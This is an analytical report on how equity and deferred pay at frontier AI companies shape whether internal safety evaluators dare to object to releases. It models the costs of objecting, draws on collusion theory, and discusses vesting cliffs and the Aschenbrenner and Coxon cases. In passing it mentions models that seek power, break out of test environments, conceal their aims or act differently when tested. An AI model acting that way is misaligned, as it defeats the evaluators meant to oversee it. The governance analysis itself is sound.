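# Deferred pay and the independence of safety staff at AI companies

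## Internal safety staff, how they are paid and what independence requires

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, employ internal safety staff to look for faults in those models and in their employers' precautions. These staff, who include internal auditors and compliance staff, test, review or limit what the company builds and releases. Their work depends on independence, which means being able to report and press an unwelcome finding without expecting to lose pay, position or prospects.

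Internal safety staff receive much of their pay as equity, a financial stake in their employer, and this pay is usually deferred. Deferred pay is pay that a company awards now but that the employee receives, or becomes free to sell, later and on conditions. Technology companies use it to recruit people they could not afford in cash and to discourage them from leaving. It also means that, for years, the management whose work safety staff are employed to criticise decides what happens to a large part of their money.

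### What the staff do and whom they answer to

The best-known part of the job is evaluation, which means testing a model during training and before release for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. At OpenAI, a head of preparedness builds the programmes that test new models before release, according to *OpenAI Is Prepared to Pay Someone $555,000* (Shibu, 2025).

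Test results then feed into a release review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks. In the version of OpenAI's policy that the study scored, a Safety Advisory Group read the reports and made recommendations to the company's leadership, which could also decide without the group. The board could reverse the leadership's decisions. Anthropic's policy had a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions. Companies revise these policies often (Anthropic released a third version of its policy while the study was in progress), so such details quickly go out of date.

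Compliance staff check whether the company follows its safety framework. This is now also a legal matter because, as Stelling and colleagues note, California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. It is still unclear what counts as a violation.

In corporate governance, internal audit is a separate function that examines whether a company's risk management works. It reports to the board instead of to management. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) places it within the "three lines" model, which most listed companies use. The first line builds and sells the product and is responsible for the risk. The second line advises, monitors and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line, and it tells the board how far to trust what the executives report. Directors need this because most of them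 work part-time and know mainly what the executives tell them.

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 AI companies' safety frameworks on whether they describe an internal audit function. Seven companies scored zero, and the highest score was Microsoft's, at 50%. A zero means only that the framework doesn't mention one. Large listed companies usually have an internal audit department, though it may not look at AI risk.

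Most internal safety staff therefore work in the first two lines of defense and answer, through their managers, to the executives who want to release the model. Schuett observed that the people who evaluate a model during training are often the people who develop it. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from Anthropic's framework whether the Responsible Scaling Officer made decisions or challenged them.

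Safety staff can challenge leadership in several ways, and the consequences for the employee tend to grow more serious with each step. An evaluator can dissent in a review, by writing that the safeguards fall short of the framework's own test or by declining to endorse the release. If managers overrule the dissent, the evaluator can go to the board. In its framework, Anthropic promised a way to report non-compliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a way to take complaints about that officer to the directors. An evaluator can go further by resigning or warning the public. In 2024 several current and former employees of frontier companies signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses the letter and notes that a company may break no law when it releases a model without following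 its own safety policy, so an employee in the signatories' position may have no lawbreaking to report. SB 53, which came later, narrows that gap.

Schuett gives the example of an engineer who becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. When equity makes up most of a person's pay, the company also has subtler ways to punish them than dismissal, which depend on how it has structured the pay package.

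### The parts of a pay package

A safety researcher at a large AI company may receive some or all of the following:

- Salary, in cash, at a rate that the contract fixes. OpenAI has advertised a safety research post on recursive self-improvement (AI systems that help to build better AI systems) at $380,000 to $500,000 a year. The listing for OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* gave $555,000.
- A bonus, usually in cash, which the employer sets after the work is done. An advertisement from OpenAI for a researcher on cybersecurity risks mentions "performance-related bonus(es) for eligible employees", so somebody has to judge both the performance and the eligibility.
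- Stock options, which give the right to buy shares at a price that the company fixes on the day of the grant. Anthropic's staff held options at an average price of $2.91, as Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reports. When the company listed in November 2026 at $83 a share, an option at that average price was worth $80.09.
- Restricted stock units (RSUs), each a promise to deliver a share once stated conditions are met. The employee pays nothing for the share, so an RSU keeps some value even if the price falls after the grant, while an option can become worthless.
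- Profit participation units (PPUs), the contractual claims on future profits that OpenAI gave staff in place of ordinary shares.
- Top-up grants, often known as refreshers: further equity awards to people who already work there, commonly after a yearly review. The company usually has no obligation to make them.

Salary is the hardest part of pay to cut, because a cut is visible and may breach the contract. An employer can reduce a bonus or top-up just by giving a less favorable review.

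### One grant from offer letter to cash

Suppose an evaluator joins a private AI company with a grant of 8,000 RSUs when a share is worth $100. The grant is worth $800,000 on paper. It vests (becomes the evaluator's property) in equal parts over four years.

The company's first decision is the size, type and conditions of the grant, which its board or a board committee normally approves. The recruit can bargain at this stage and may have offers from competitors, but few people examine an equity plan's cancellation terms as closely as the size of the grant.

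Vesting usually depends on staying employed, so a decision to keep or dismiss the evaluator also affects their unvested units. Many grants begin with a cliff, a first period in which nothing vests, which the company can shorten or lengthen for new staff. *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants*, from Particle.news, reports that OpenAI told employees it had ended a six-month wait before equity begins to vest, though this is an aggregator's summary and so a weak source for the detail. At private companies, RSUs often have a second vesting condition, such as a stock market listing.

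If the share price has doubled to $200 after two years, the vested half of the units is worth $800,000, and so is the unvested half. An evaluator who leaves then gives up $800,000, as much as the whole grant was worth on the first day, even though half the vesting period has passed.

The vested half is not yet cash, because shares in a private company usually come with limits on transfer. Staff wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors or the company buy shares from eligible holders at a set price. The company decides whether to hold one, who is eligible and how much each person may sell. A listing brings a lock-up, a period in which existing holders may not sell. Before Anthropic's listing, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* described a plan to let existing shareholders sell some stock in the offering,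 and discussion of longer lock-ups than usual. For an employee with most of their wealth in the company, such choices can determine when they can buy a house or afford to resign.

The company makes its last decisions about an evaluator's pay when the evaluator leaves. Unvested units normally lapse unless the company treats the person as a "good leaver", who keeps some or all of them because of their reason for leaving. Someone who holds options may have only a few months to find the money to buy the shares. Some plans also let the company buy back or cancel vested equity, and OpenAI used the threat of cancellation in its exit agreements until 2024. The company can act on a safety objection at any of these points without mentioning it.

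### How large the equity is

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people, according to Fore's *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. That is three to four times the base salary in the safety research advertisement and nearly three times the salary of the head of preparedness. TechSpot puts it at 34 times the typical figure for 18 other large technology companies before they went public. Stock pay came to 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue, against 32.6% at Palantir and 14.6% at Alphabet, in a comparison reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. The average for the 18 companies was about 6%.

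The available figures for Anthropic measure the total stock awards that staff have accumulated over the years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) cites the final prospectus, which lists about 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion under RSUs. At the offer price of $83, these shares average $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees, or roughly $43 million after subtracting what option holders must pay for their shares.

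Few employees hold close to the average amount. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and 600 early employees had more than $100 million. If those estimates are right, the median employee held about $10 million, which is still 20 years of pay at $500,000 a year. Some of that equity has not yet vested, and the estimates cover engineers and sales staff as well as safety researchers, whose holdings could be higher or lower.

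Company accounts show a much smaller number. Anthropic recorded $1.07 billion of stock-based pay for the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026), or about $200,000 per employee for the quarter. Accounting rules generally value an award on the day it is granted and spread that expense over the vesting period. An employee deciding whether to object looks at today's price, which can be far higher than the grant-day value after a steep rise. The current value of what an employee could still lose is therefore the better measure for judging independence.

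### Independence of position and independence of pay

Independence of position concerns whom safety staff report to, who can dismiss them, what information they may see, and whether they can reach the board. Independence of pay concerns who sets their pay, what makes it rise or fall, and who can withhold it. Most proposals for AI companies deal with position. Schuett's proposed internal audit function, for example, would get its independence from reporting directly to the board.

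Even a sound reporting line can fail to protect independence when management controls equity. If only the board can dismiss the head of internal audit, but the chief executive's staff recommend the size of each top-up grant and decide who may sell in the next tender offer, the protection from dismissal covers only the salary, and a salary of $500,000 may be the smaller part of the package. Schuett concedes that senior management "often finds informal ways to exercise influence" over auditors who are formally independent of it, and recommends outside assurance as a complement. Discretion over equity is an obvious candidate for such informal influence.

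Pay can also weaken independence unintentionally. An employee who owns shares gains when the company's value rises, and a delayed release may hold that value down. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that staff may censor themselves in front of outside reviewers if a release or a higher market value rewards everyone. It cites research on how groups behave under collective rewards, so the effect inside AI companies is only a reasonable inference. Owning shares can also give employees a reason to oppose a rushed release, because it can hurt the company too. Schuett's example is Alphabet, which lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

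Secure pay does little good if leadership can leave safety staff out of meetings. An adviser on a fixed fee in that position has nothing to fear but little influence.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its listing, describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the board, as an intended body of "financially disinterested trustees". The staff who test the models, by contrast, can hold options and RSUs like their colleagues, so they have a financial interest in the share price. The special class of stock that the company planned for employees carries votes only on limited matters.

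### Why banks and audit firms are the comparison

Finance has long had to deal with people being paid by the business they check. A bank pays the staff of its own control functions (risk management, compliance and internal audit), and a company pays the audit firm that examines its accounts. After repeated failures, regulators wrote rules on how such people may earn and what they may own, including rules that keep the pay of a bank's control staff separate from the results of the units they oversee. Stelling and colleagues suggest that risk governance at AI companies may be weak because the companies haven't adopted practices that banking, aviation and nuclear power have long used. AI companies may likewise be able to adopt existing rules on pay.

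Licensing weakens the comparison between external auditors and AI evaluators. A professional body or regulator can take away an external auditor's licence, which gives the auditor a stronger reason to refuse a client than any one fee gives them to accept. Nobody licenses AI evaluators. The gap is smaller for internal auditors, who usually have a certificate but, as Schuett notes, do not need one.

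There is also no settled standard for judging whether a safety finding is correct. A financial auditor can check accounts against a recognised accounting standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that auditors can assess an AI company against its own policies, the law or industry best practice, and these may give different answers. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Colleagues can therefore disagree in good faith about whether an evaluator who says a model is too dangerous to release is right or too cautious. This matters for pay because a remuneration committee (the board committee that oversees pay) will struggle to tell whether a manager who marks the evaluator down for poor judgement is punishing dissent or sincerely thinks the judgement poor.

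The last difference is the amount of money at stake. Under European guidelines, banks should pay control staff mostly in fixed amounts. A company that gives its safety researchers equity worth three or four times their salary could meet that standard only by making salary the larger part of their pay, while competitors went on offering the equity.

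## How pay enters the decision to object

An evaluator who thinks a model is unsafe to release has to decide whether to say so and how far to press the point. At an AI company, objecting can put several years of equity at risk. A simple formula for the expected cost of objecting helps show which parts of a pay package matter most.

### The expected cost of an objection

Compare an evaluator who objects with the same evaluator keeping quiet. The cost of objecting depends on six quantities:

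- U, the value of the evaluator's unvested pay at today's share price
- V, the value of pay that has vested but that the evaluator has not yet sold
- W, the other costs of losing the job, such as months without a salary
- r, the probability that the company dismisses the evaluator for objecting
- c, the probability that the evaluator loses the vested pay as well
- d, the fraction by which the objection lowers the share price, for instance by delaying a release

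The expected cost, L, is:

L = r(U + W) + (1 − r)dU + cV + (1 − c)dV

A dismissed evaluator loses U and W. An evaluator who keeps the job keeps the unvested pay, but its value falls by the fraction d. The evaluator likewise either loses vested pay or keeps it at the lower price.

Suppose the evaluator values a successful objection at an amount of money B, and p is the chance that an objection succeeds. The evaluator objects if p × B is greater than L.

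In this invented example, an evaluator has $3 million unvested (about two years of OpenAI's average stock pay in 2025) and $2 million vested but unsold, and faces $200,000 in other costs. The chance of dismissal is 20%, the chance of losing vested pay is 5%, and the objection would lower the share price by 1%. The four terms of the formula are $640,000, $24,000, $100,000 and $19,000, so L is $783,000. If the objection has a one in four chance of success, the evaluator must value success at more than $3.1 million to go ahead. If the chance is one in ten, the threshold rises to $7.8 million. Leaders can therefore discourage objections by routinely ignoring them, without punishing anyone.

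The next table doubles each input in turn and leaves the others alone.

| Input doubled | From | To | Expected cost L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | | | $783,000 |
| Chance of dismissal, r | 20% | 40% | $1,417,000 |
| Unvested pay, U | $3m | $6m | $1,407,000 |
| Vested, unsold pay, V | $2m | $4m | $902,000 |
| Chance of losing vested pay, c | 5% | 10% | $882,000 |
| Fall in share price, d | 1% | 2% | $826,000 |
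| Other job-loss costs, W | $0.2m | $0.4m | $823,000 |

The lock-in effect, which is the cost that unvested pay adds to the risk of dismissal (r × U), accounts for $600,000, or 77%, of the base-case cost, and it rises with the share price. Resigning in protest makes the loss of unvested pay certain, so r becomes 100% and L rises to $3.3 million.

The discretion effect (c × V) is the cost that comes from the company's power over pay the employee has already earned. It is only $100,000 here because c is 5%. If the evaluator thinks there is an even chance of losing vested pay, L more than doubles to $1.67 million and the discretion effect becomes the largest part of it. Because c depends on the evaluator's belief, a threat can raise it even if the company never carries it out. If the company only blocks a sale, the employee loses part of the value of V, which works like a smaller rise in c.

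The ownership effect is the money an employee loses as a shareholder when an objection lowers the share price. It is $43,000 in the base case and, unlike lock-in and discretion, does not depend on retaliation. An evaluator certain to keep both the job and the vested pay would still lose $50,000 by objecting. The effect grows with total holdings, so for an early employee with $30 million of vested stock it would be $309,000. If the objection spares the company a costly accident, the share price ends up higher than it otherwise would have (d is negative), and the effect becomes a reason to object.

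The formula omits some costs and benefits. An evaluator who stays may receive a smaller top-up grant, and a 30% chance of missing one worth $500,000 would add $150,000 to L. A competitor may replace some of the lost equity, which would reduce L. Dismissal and the loss of vested pay are also likely to happen together. This doesn't change the average cost, but it makes the worst case, a loss of $5.2 million at once, more likely. Most people would pay more than the average cost to avoid such a risk.

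### Paying a monitor to keep quiet

The formula treats the company's response as fixed. Economists have studied the wider problem of how an owner should pay a monitor when the people being inspected can also reward the monitor.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper; journal version 1986) describes a principal who owns the business, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who reports on the agent. In one example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and a production engineer inspects a sample. The owner sees only that the parts arrive. If the owner can observe every payment between the other two, the solution is to pay the engineer a fixed income. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and fixed pay also costs the owner the least because the engineer dislikes risk.

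Private deals between the engineer and the worker undo this solution, because the two can report too few faults and share the extra money the owner pays out. In Tirole's example, no reward can then get the engineer to report honestly, so the owner would not hire one. This result is extreme, and Tirole notes that it need not hold if the owner can later observe something related to the true quality. Tirole also expects most hidden payments to take forms other than money, and cites studies of French state enterprises in which foremen sided with their workers and kept information from their superiors.

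At an AI company, the board is in the owner's position, the executives are in the worker's and the evaluator is in the engineer's. Unlike the worker, the executives influence the evaluator's official pay. They can reward silence with a generous top-up grant, at the shareholders' expense, and describe it as recognition of good work. The board may also want the release as much as the executives do. Vafaï's *La collusion dans les firmes* is closer to that situation because it extends the standard theory to deals between the principal and the supervisor.

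*A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (Suzuki, 2011) sets out a version of the theory in which the amount needed to outbid a side payment depends on what the agent gains from concealment and how much value the payment loses in transfer. If concealment is worth $10 million to a manager, and each dollar of favours is worth only 60 cents to the auditor, the owner must offer the auditor $6 million for the finding. A top-up grant is an efficient way to buy silence because it loses almost no value, whereas clumsy or risky favours lose a lot.

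Fixed pay therefore solves only part of the problem. It removes the monitor's own reason to slant a report, but it doesn't offset an offer from someone else.

Buying silence can also weaken a company's other incentives. Friebel and Guriev (2012), in *Whistle-Blowing and Incentives in Firms*, modelled a top manager who plans to overstate earnings and a division manager who may have evidence of the plan. The division manager is more likely to have this evidence when the division has done badly, and top management may then pay for silence. To use invented figures, suppose a division manager earns $300,000 in a good year and $200,000 in a bad one. If top management pays $60,000 for silence only in bad years, the gap shrinks from $100,000 to $40,000, and the manager has less reason to work hard. The model is about accounts, and its potential whistleblower runs a division rather than checking for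 problems professionally. It therefore fits an engineer on a product team who learns of a safety problem better than it fits an evaluator whose main job is to find one.

Much of this theory assumes that the monitor holds what economists call hard information. *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information* (Baliga, 1999) describes this roughly as information that the monitor can hide but that others can verify once they see it. A log of a model breaking out of its test environment comes close. A judgement that the model is probably concealing its aims is much harder to verify, so executives can dismiss it as a mistake without paying anyone to withdraw it. The theory therefore probably understates how easily a company can suppress less certain findings.

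### Internal auditors, external auditors and second opinions

One response is to bring in a checker whom the executives cannot reward. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) compares two kinds of auditor available to shareholders who know less than their manager does. In the model, internal auditors cost nothing extra but may collude with the manager, while external auditors cost money and never collude. The shareholders' best contract may include random external audits.

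In the same model, auditors are useful only if the manager has a lot to lose from a bad report. But a manager with more to lose will offer a larger bribe, which raises the cost of keeping the auditor honest. By the same reasoning, raising the fines for breaking a safety framework would make an evaluator's silence more valuable to executives, so a legislature that raises fines would have a stronger reason to protect evaluators' pay as well.

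The main limitation of this model is that it assumes the external auditor is honest, when real audit firms depend on fees. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) dropped the assumption that a company can commit in advance to carrying out audits. They found that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, even with very stiff penalties for fraud. They take this as a reason for independent external auditing, but an external auditor must also be hard to compromise.

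If any checker might take a bribe, a company can use two. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, analysed a manager who can bribe both. Suppose concealment is worth $10 million to the manager. With one checker, the owner would have to match the whole $10 million to be sure of the truth, and so would gain nothing from the inspection. With two, the manager has to split the money and can offer each at most $5 million. The owner promises slightly more than $5 million to a checker who exposes the other's false report, and threatens the one who lied with a penalty worth more than $5 million. Each checker then does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. Because both report honestly, the owner never pays the reward, and the only added cost is the second checker.

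Sending the second checker only some of the time would be cheaper. In the paper's analysis, this works if the owner sometimes tells the second checker that another checker has already reported, and the manager doesn't know whether the owner has done so. A checker who knows that a colleague has taken a bribe can collect the reward by exposing it, and so will ask for a larger bribe than the manager can afford.

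Both versions work only if the checkers cannot coordinate, and Kofman and Lawarrée note that collusion becomes more likely when the same people deal with each other repeatedly. Two evaluation teams at one AI company usually know each other and review one release after another. Pairing an outside evaluator with an internal team fits the theory better. The theory also requires evidence that shows who lied, and there may be none when two honest evaluators disagree about the same model.

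### Measurable work and the work nobody counts

A company could instead try to reward good safety work with performance bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why this can go wrong. In their model, an employee divides attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In the simplest case, the tasks compete for the same hours, and the employee spends time on the task with the highest reward per hour. If the employer pays for one task and cannot pay for a second, the employee neglects the second.

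An evaluator might either run standard tests or look for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. A bonus for each completed test would produce many tests and little of the search. If the search is essential, the company is better off paying a fixed salary, even though it can count the tests and the evaluator would respond to the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom set out to explain why employers often pay fixed wages in these conditions.

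Their result relies on people doing a reasonable amount of work without extra pay, since otherwise they would do no work for a fixed wage. It also weakens when doing one task helps with another. If evaluators come across unexpected dangers by running standard tests, rewarding the tests also encourages the discovery of those dangers.

Equity raises a similar problem. The share price responds quickly to a successful release, but it may take years to respond to a danger that an evaluator missed, and may never respond to one that an evaluator prevented. Stock therefore rewards evaluators more reliably for helping with a launch than for catching dangers, which is the work that only they do.

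Pay can also affect evaluators before they have anything to object to. In *Two types of collusion in a model of hierarchical agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extended Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes a payment to stop monitoring. They found that an owner can ignore this danger when monitoring is likely to produce information at low cost. Automated tests that run on every new model meet this condition. A months-long investigation into whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test is less likely to meet it, and an evaluator can drop such a project without having to hide a result.

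### Safety staff who act from conviction

Many people take safety jobs because they think AI could cause a catastrophe, and some would object whatever it cost them. The formula covers them because a person with strong convictions has a high B. Some people also value speaking up even if it achieves nothing, and the formula can include this as an amount added to p × B.

Dividing L by p gives the price of conviction, which is the least that success must be worth to a person for them to object. Suppose the value evaluators place on success is spread evenly between zero and $10 million, and an objection has a one in four chance of succeeding. In the base case, 69% would object. If the company doubles their unvested pay, the price rises from $3.1 million to $5.6 million and the share who would object falls to 44%. These figures are also invented, but they show how pay can keep some members of a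 committed team from objecting even when their beliefs haven't changed.

Pay affects who joins the safety team. A company that offers modest pay and a serious safety mission may attract people with a high B, while very large equity grants will also attract people who mainly want the equity. The people with the strongest convictions may resign after losing a few disputes, which would lower the team's average conviction.

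Boards and recruiters cannot easily tell which evaluators would object even if doing so put their pay at risk. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), Kofman and Lawarrée studied a company that doesn't know whether its auditor is honest. To prevent collusion, it has to reward all auditors for refusing bribes, including honest ones who would have refused anyway. A company that relies on honesty saves this money, but its dishonest auditors can then take bribes, which weakens the deterrent. Protecting evaluators' pay is wasteful in the same way, since some of the protection goes to people who would have objected without it.

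Paying people to do the right thing might also weaken their wish to do it. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo tested this in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2017), a laboratory experiment on reporting wrongdoing that benefits a company at the public's expense. Financial rewards made participants significantly more likely to report and did not substantially displace motives that came from expecting others' approval or disapproval. A laboratory cannot reproduce the loss of several million dollars or a career. The experiment also tested rewards for reporting, while most proposals for safety staff would only remove a penalty. Removing a penalty seems even less likely than a reward to discourage someone with strong convictions.

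### Whether banked wealth makes people freer to speak

High pay may also make staff more independent. An employee with $20 million in the bank can afford to lose a job, while a colleague with a mortgage and little savings may not be able to.

The formula leaves this out because it counts every dollar equally. A common alternative assumes that a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to rich and poor. Take two evaluators who each face a 20% chance of losing $3 million of unvested pay, one with $500,000 in the bank and the other with $20 million. The average loss is $600,000 for both. Under the alternative, the poorer evaluator would give up about $1.13 million to avoid the risk and the richer one about $630,000. The poorer evaluator's expected loss of well-being is about 14 times as large, so that person would need a much stronger conviction to object.

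This is a good argument for paying safety staff well in cash or letting them sell their shares early. It supports large equity grants less clearly, because a dismissed employee can't pay rent with vested shares they can't yet sell.

Employees can also lose much of the freedom they gained from old grants when they receive new ones. If the richer evaluator has $30 million still to vest instead of $3 million, the expected loss of well-being becomes more than six times as large, and nearly half that of the poorer colleague. Freedom to object depends on how much a person has saved compared with how much the company can still withhold. Employees who joined early and have sold some of their shares are likely to be in the strongest position, while a recent recruit with a large first grant and few savings is in the weakest.

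## Vesting schedules and cliffs

A vesting schedule sets how much equity an employee would lose if the job ended on a given day. The amount changes from month to month, so an evaluator whose job ends over an objection can lose far more at some times than at others.

### The standard schedule

American technology companies commonly spread a grant over four years with a one-year cliff. The first 25% vests at the end of the first year (Walker 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*), and the rest usually vests in equal monthly or quarterly parts. Walker, who works for Carta, a company that sells equity management software, notes that start-ups have used the cliff for decades to keep staff.

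Suppose an evaluator receives a $4 million grant that vests monthly over 48 months with a 12-month cliff, and the share price stays the same. Each month of work earns about $83,000 of equity. After 11 months, none of the roughly $917,000 earned so far has vested. At month 12, $1 million vests at once, and at month 13 the vested total rises to about $1.08 million. If the grant vested quarterly after the cliff instead, the next $250,000 would vest at month 15.

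If a year's worth of stock, say $1 million, vests at a 12-month cliff and the rest vests in equal monthly amounts, staying for the twelfth month is worth 12 times as much as staying for a later one. An evaluator who finds a problem in month 11 has an obvious reason to wait a few weeks before mentioning it, and the model may be on sale by then. The company also saves $1 million of stock if it dismisses the evaluator before the cliff. Quarterly vesting creates the same problem on a smaller scale every three months.

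### How a rising share price strengthens lock-in

Companies often quote a grant in dollars but convert it into a fixed number of units at the start. At $100 a share, a $4 million grant becomes 40,000 units. If the share price has risen fivefold by month 24, the 20,000 units still unvested are worth $10 million, two and a half times the entire grant's original value.

The next table follows this grant at a constant share price and at a price that rises fivefold every 24 months.

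| Month | Vested, at grant price | Unvested, constant price | Unvested, rising price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $4.00m | $4.0m |
| 11 | $0 | $4.00m | $8.4m |
| 13 | $1.08m | $2.92m | $7.0m |
| 24 | $2.00m | $2.00m | $10.0m |
| 33 | $2.75m | $1.25m | $11.4m |
| 47 | $3.92m | $0.08m | $1.9m |

At a constant price, the evaluator has less to lose as time passes. At the rising price, which increases fivefold in two years (about 6.9% a month), the value of the unvested units drops when a quarter of the grant vests at month 12. It then grows until month 33 because the price rises faster than the remaining units vest. In month 25, for example, one twenty-fourth of the remaining units vest, so a price rise above 4.3% that month leaves the evaluator with more at stake than before.

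If an evaluator has a 20% chance of being dismissed at month 24, the expected loss of unvested pay is $400,000 at the constant share price and $2 million at the rising one. This increase can happen without any action by a manager, a request for more equity from the evaluator, or a board discussion of whether safety staff have too much to lose. EconoTimes counts 2.8 billion Anthropic shares under employee options and RSUs, so each extra dollar on the share price adds about $2.8 billion to what staff hold, vested and unvested together.

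A rising share price also means that colleagues who do the same job can have different amounts to lose by leaving. An evaluator who joins at month 24 with a $4 million grant has $4 million to lose, while the one who joined two years earlier has $10 million to lose and probably knows more about where the problems are. If the share price falls, employees lose less by leaving.

### Back-loaded schedules and second conditions

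Some companies vest most of a grant in the later years. Amazon long used a schedule of 5% in the first year, 15% in the second and 40% in each of the last two. On the same $4 million grant, this schedule would leave 80% unvested at month 24 instead of half. After a fivefold price rise, the evaluator would have $16 million to lose. A front-loaded schedule of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would reduce that to $6 million.

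RSUs at private companies often vest only after the employee has completed the required service and the company has been sold or listed, usually for tax reasons. American staff owe income tax on an RSU when they receive the share, so without the second condition they could owe tax on shares they could not sell.

The effect on independence depends on how the plan treats people who leave between the two events. Many plans let them keep the units they have served the time for, and deliver the shares if a sale or listing happens before a deadline. A stricter plan requires the person to still be an employee on the day of the listing. Under that plan, the evaluator at month 24 would have all $20 million at stake, including the half they had already worked for. A listing satisfies the second condition for all staff at once, although they may not be allowed to sell their shares until later.

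### Top-up grants and performance ratings

A manager can cut an evaluator's top-up grant just by giving a lower rating. The original grant is harder to take away because the company has already promised it. The manager normally has to dismiss the evaluator to cancel the unvested part, and a dismissal requires a reason, the help of the personnel department and sometimes a lawyer.

In a prospectus passage reproduced by the law firm Cooley, a company calls equity "an important retention tool" and gives its compensation committee discretion over grants to executives and other employees. A committee cannot judge thousands of employees individually, so it is likely to approve a budget and a grant range for each performance rating, and let managers decide the ratings.

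Suppose an average rating brings a $1 million top-up and a low one brings nothing. An evaluator with $2 million of the original grant unvested thinks that objecting to a release carries a 2% chance of dismissal and a 40% chance of getting a low rating instead of an average one. The expected loss is $40,000 from dismissal and $400,000 from a low rating. Even if the unvested part had grown to $10 million, the expected loss from dismissal would be only $200,000. These numbers are invented, but a manager who would hesitate to dismiss a safety researcher may well be willing to give one a low rating.

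The leverage grows as the original grant runs out. By the start of the fifth year, that grant has fully vested. If the evaluator has received a $1 million top-up at each anniversary, each vesting over four years, all $2.5 million of their unvested equity comes from top-ups. Without any top-ups, the amount vesting each year would drop from $1 million to zero.

A missed top-up is also hard to make up for later. At $100 a share, a $1 million grant comes to 10,000 units. If the company relents a year later, when the price is $200, a grant of the same dollar value comes to only 5,000.

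Ratings are a poor measure of safety work even when nobody wants to punish staff for objecting. Reviews at technology companies tend to reward "impact", which is easiest to show with a finished product. An evaluator who spent six months showing that a model should not be released has no launch to point to. Managers often settle ratings in a joint meeting, where the head of a delayed product can describe the evaluator, perhaps accurately, as difficult to work with.

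### Shorter cliffs and the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI cut its cliff from 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending the cliff entirely, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The article relays a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. xAI had made a similar change that summer. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the company wanted new employees to take risks without worrying about being dismissed before their first equity vested.

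OpenAI acknowledged that a cliff can make people cautious, but did not say which risks it had in mind. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) attributes the end of the restriction to competition for researchers. Walker agrees, reasoning that OpenAI would rather see a few people leave early with a large sum than fail to hire the best candidates. A company may drop a policy it adopted to attract recruits once they are easier to find.

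An earlier case at OpenAI shows how a cliff can matter to safety staff. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on superalignment, the company's project to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described writing a memo that called OpenAI's protection against technology theft badly inadequate. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and HR formally warned him for doing so.

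OpenAI later dismissed Aschenbrenner and told employees that he had leaked information. He says this referred to a document of safety ideas that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* also reports that he denied the document was sensitive. By his account, the company told him that it would only have warned him about the leak if it had not already warned him over the memo.

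Aschenbrenner told Patel that the dismissal came "right before my cliff". OpenAI still offered him the equity, worth close to $1 million, if he signed its exit papers, but he refused. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, doubts that the timing was a coincidence, but warns that this is one side of the story and that OpenAI had not replied more than a week after the interview. The timing is weak evidence of a motive, since anyone dismissed in their first year leaves before a 12-month cliff. The offer is more informative because it suggests that the company could waive the cliff when it wanted a signature, and so could use unvested equity to bargain over what a former employee might say.

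Ending the cliff removes part of this problem, but only for staff who have not yet reached it. In the $4 million example, an evaluator who loses the job at month 11 would keep $917,000 instead of nothing. The evaluator would still lose the remaining $3.08 million, so at a constant share price the change reduces the loss by less than a quarter.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports. He had worked at the two companies for a total of three years. He did not work on safety but on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from a very large body of data.

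Anthropic employees had to stay for six months before any equity vested, Coxon told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He left after four months, so he received none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

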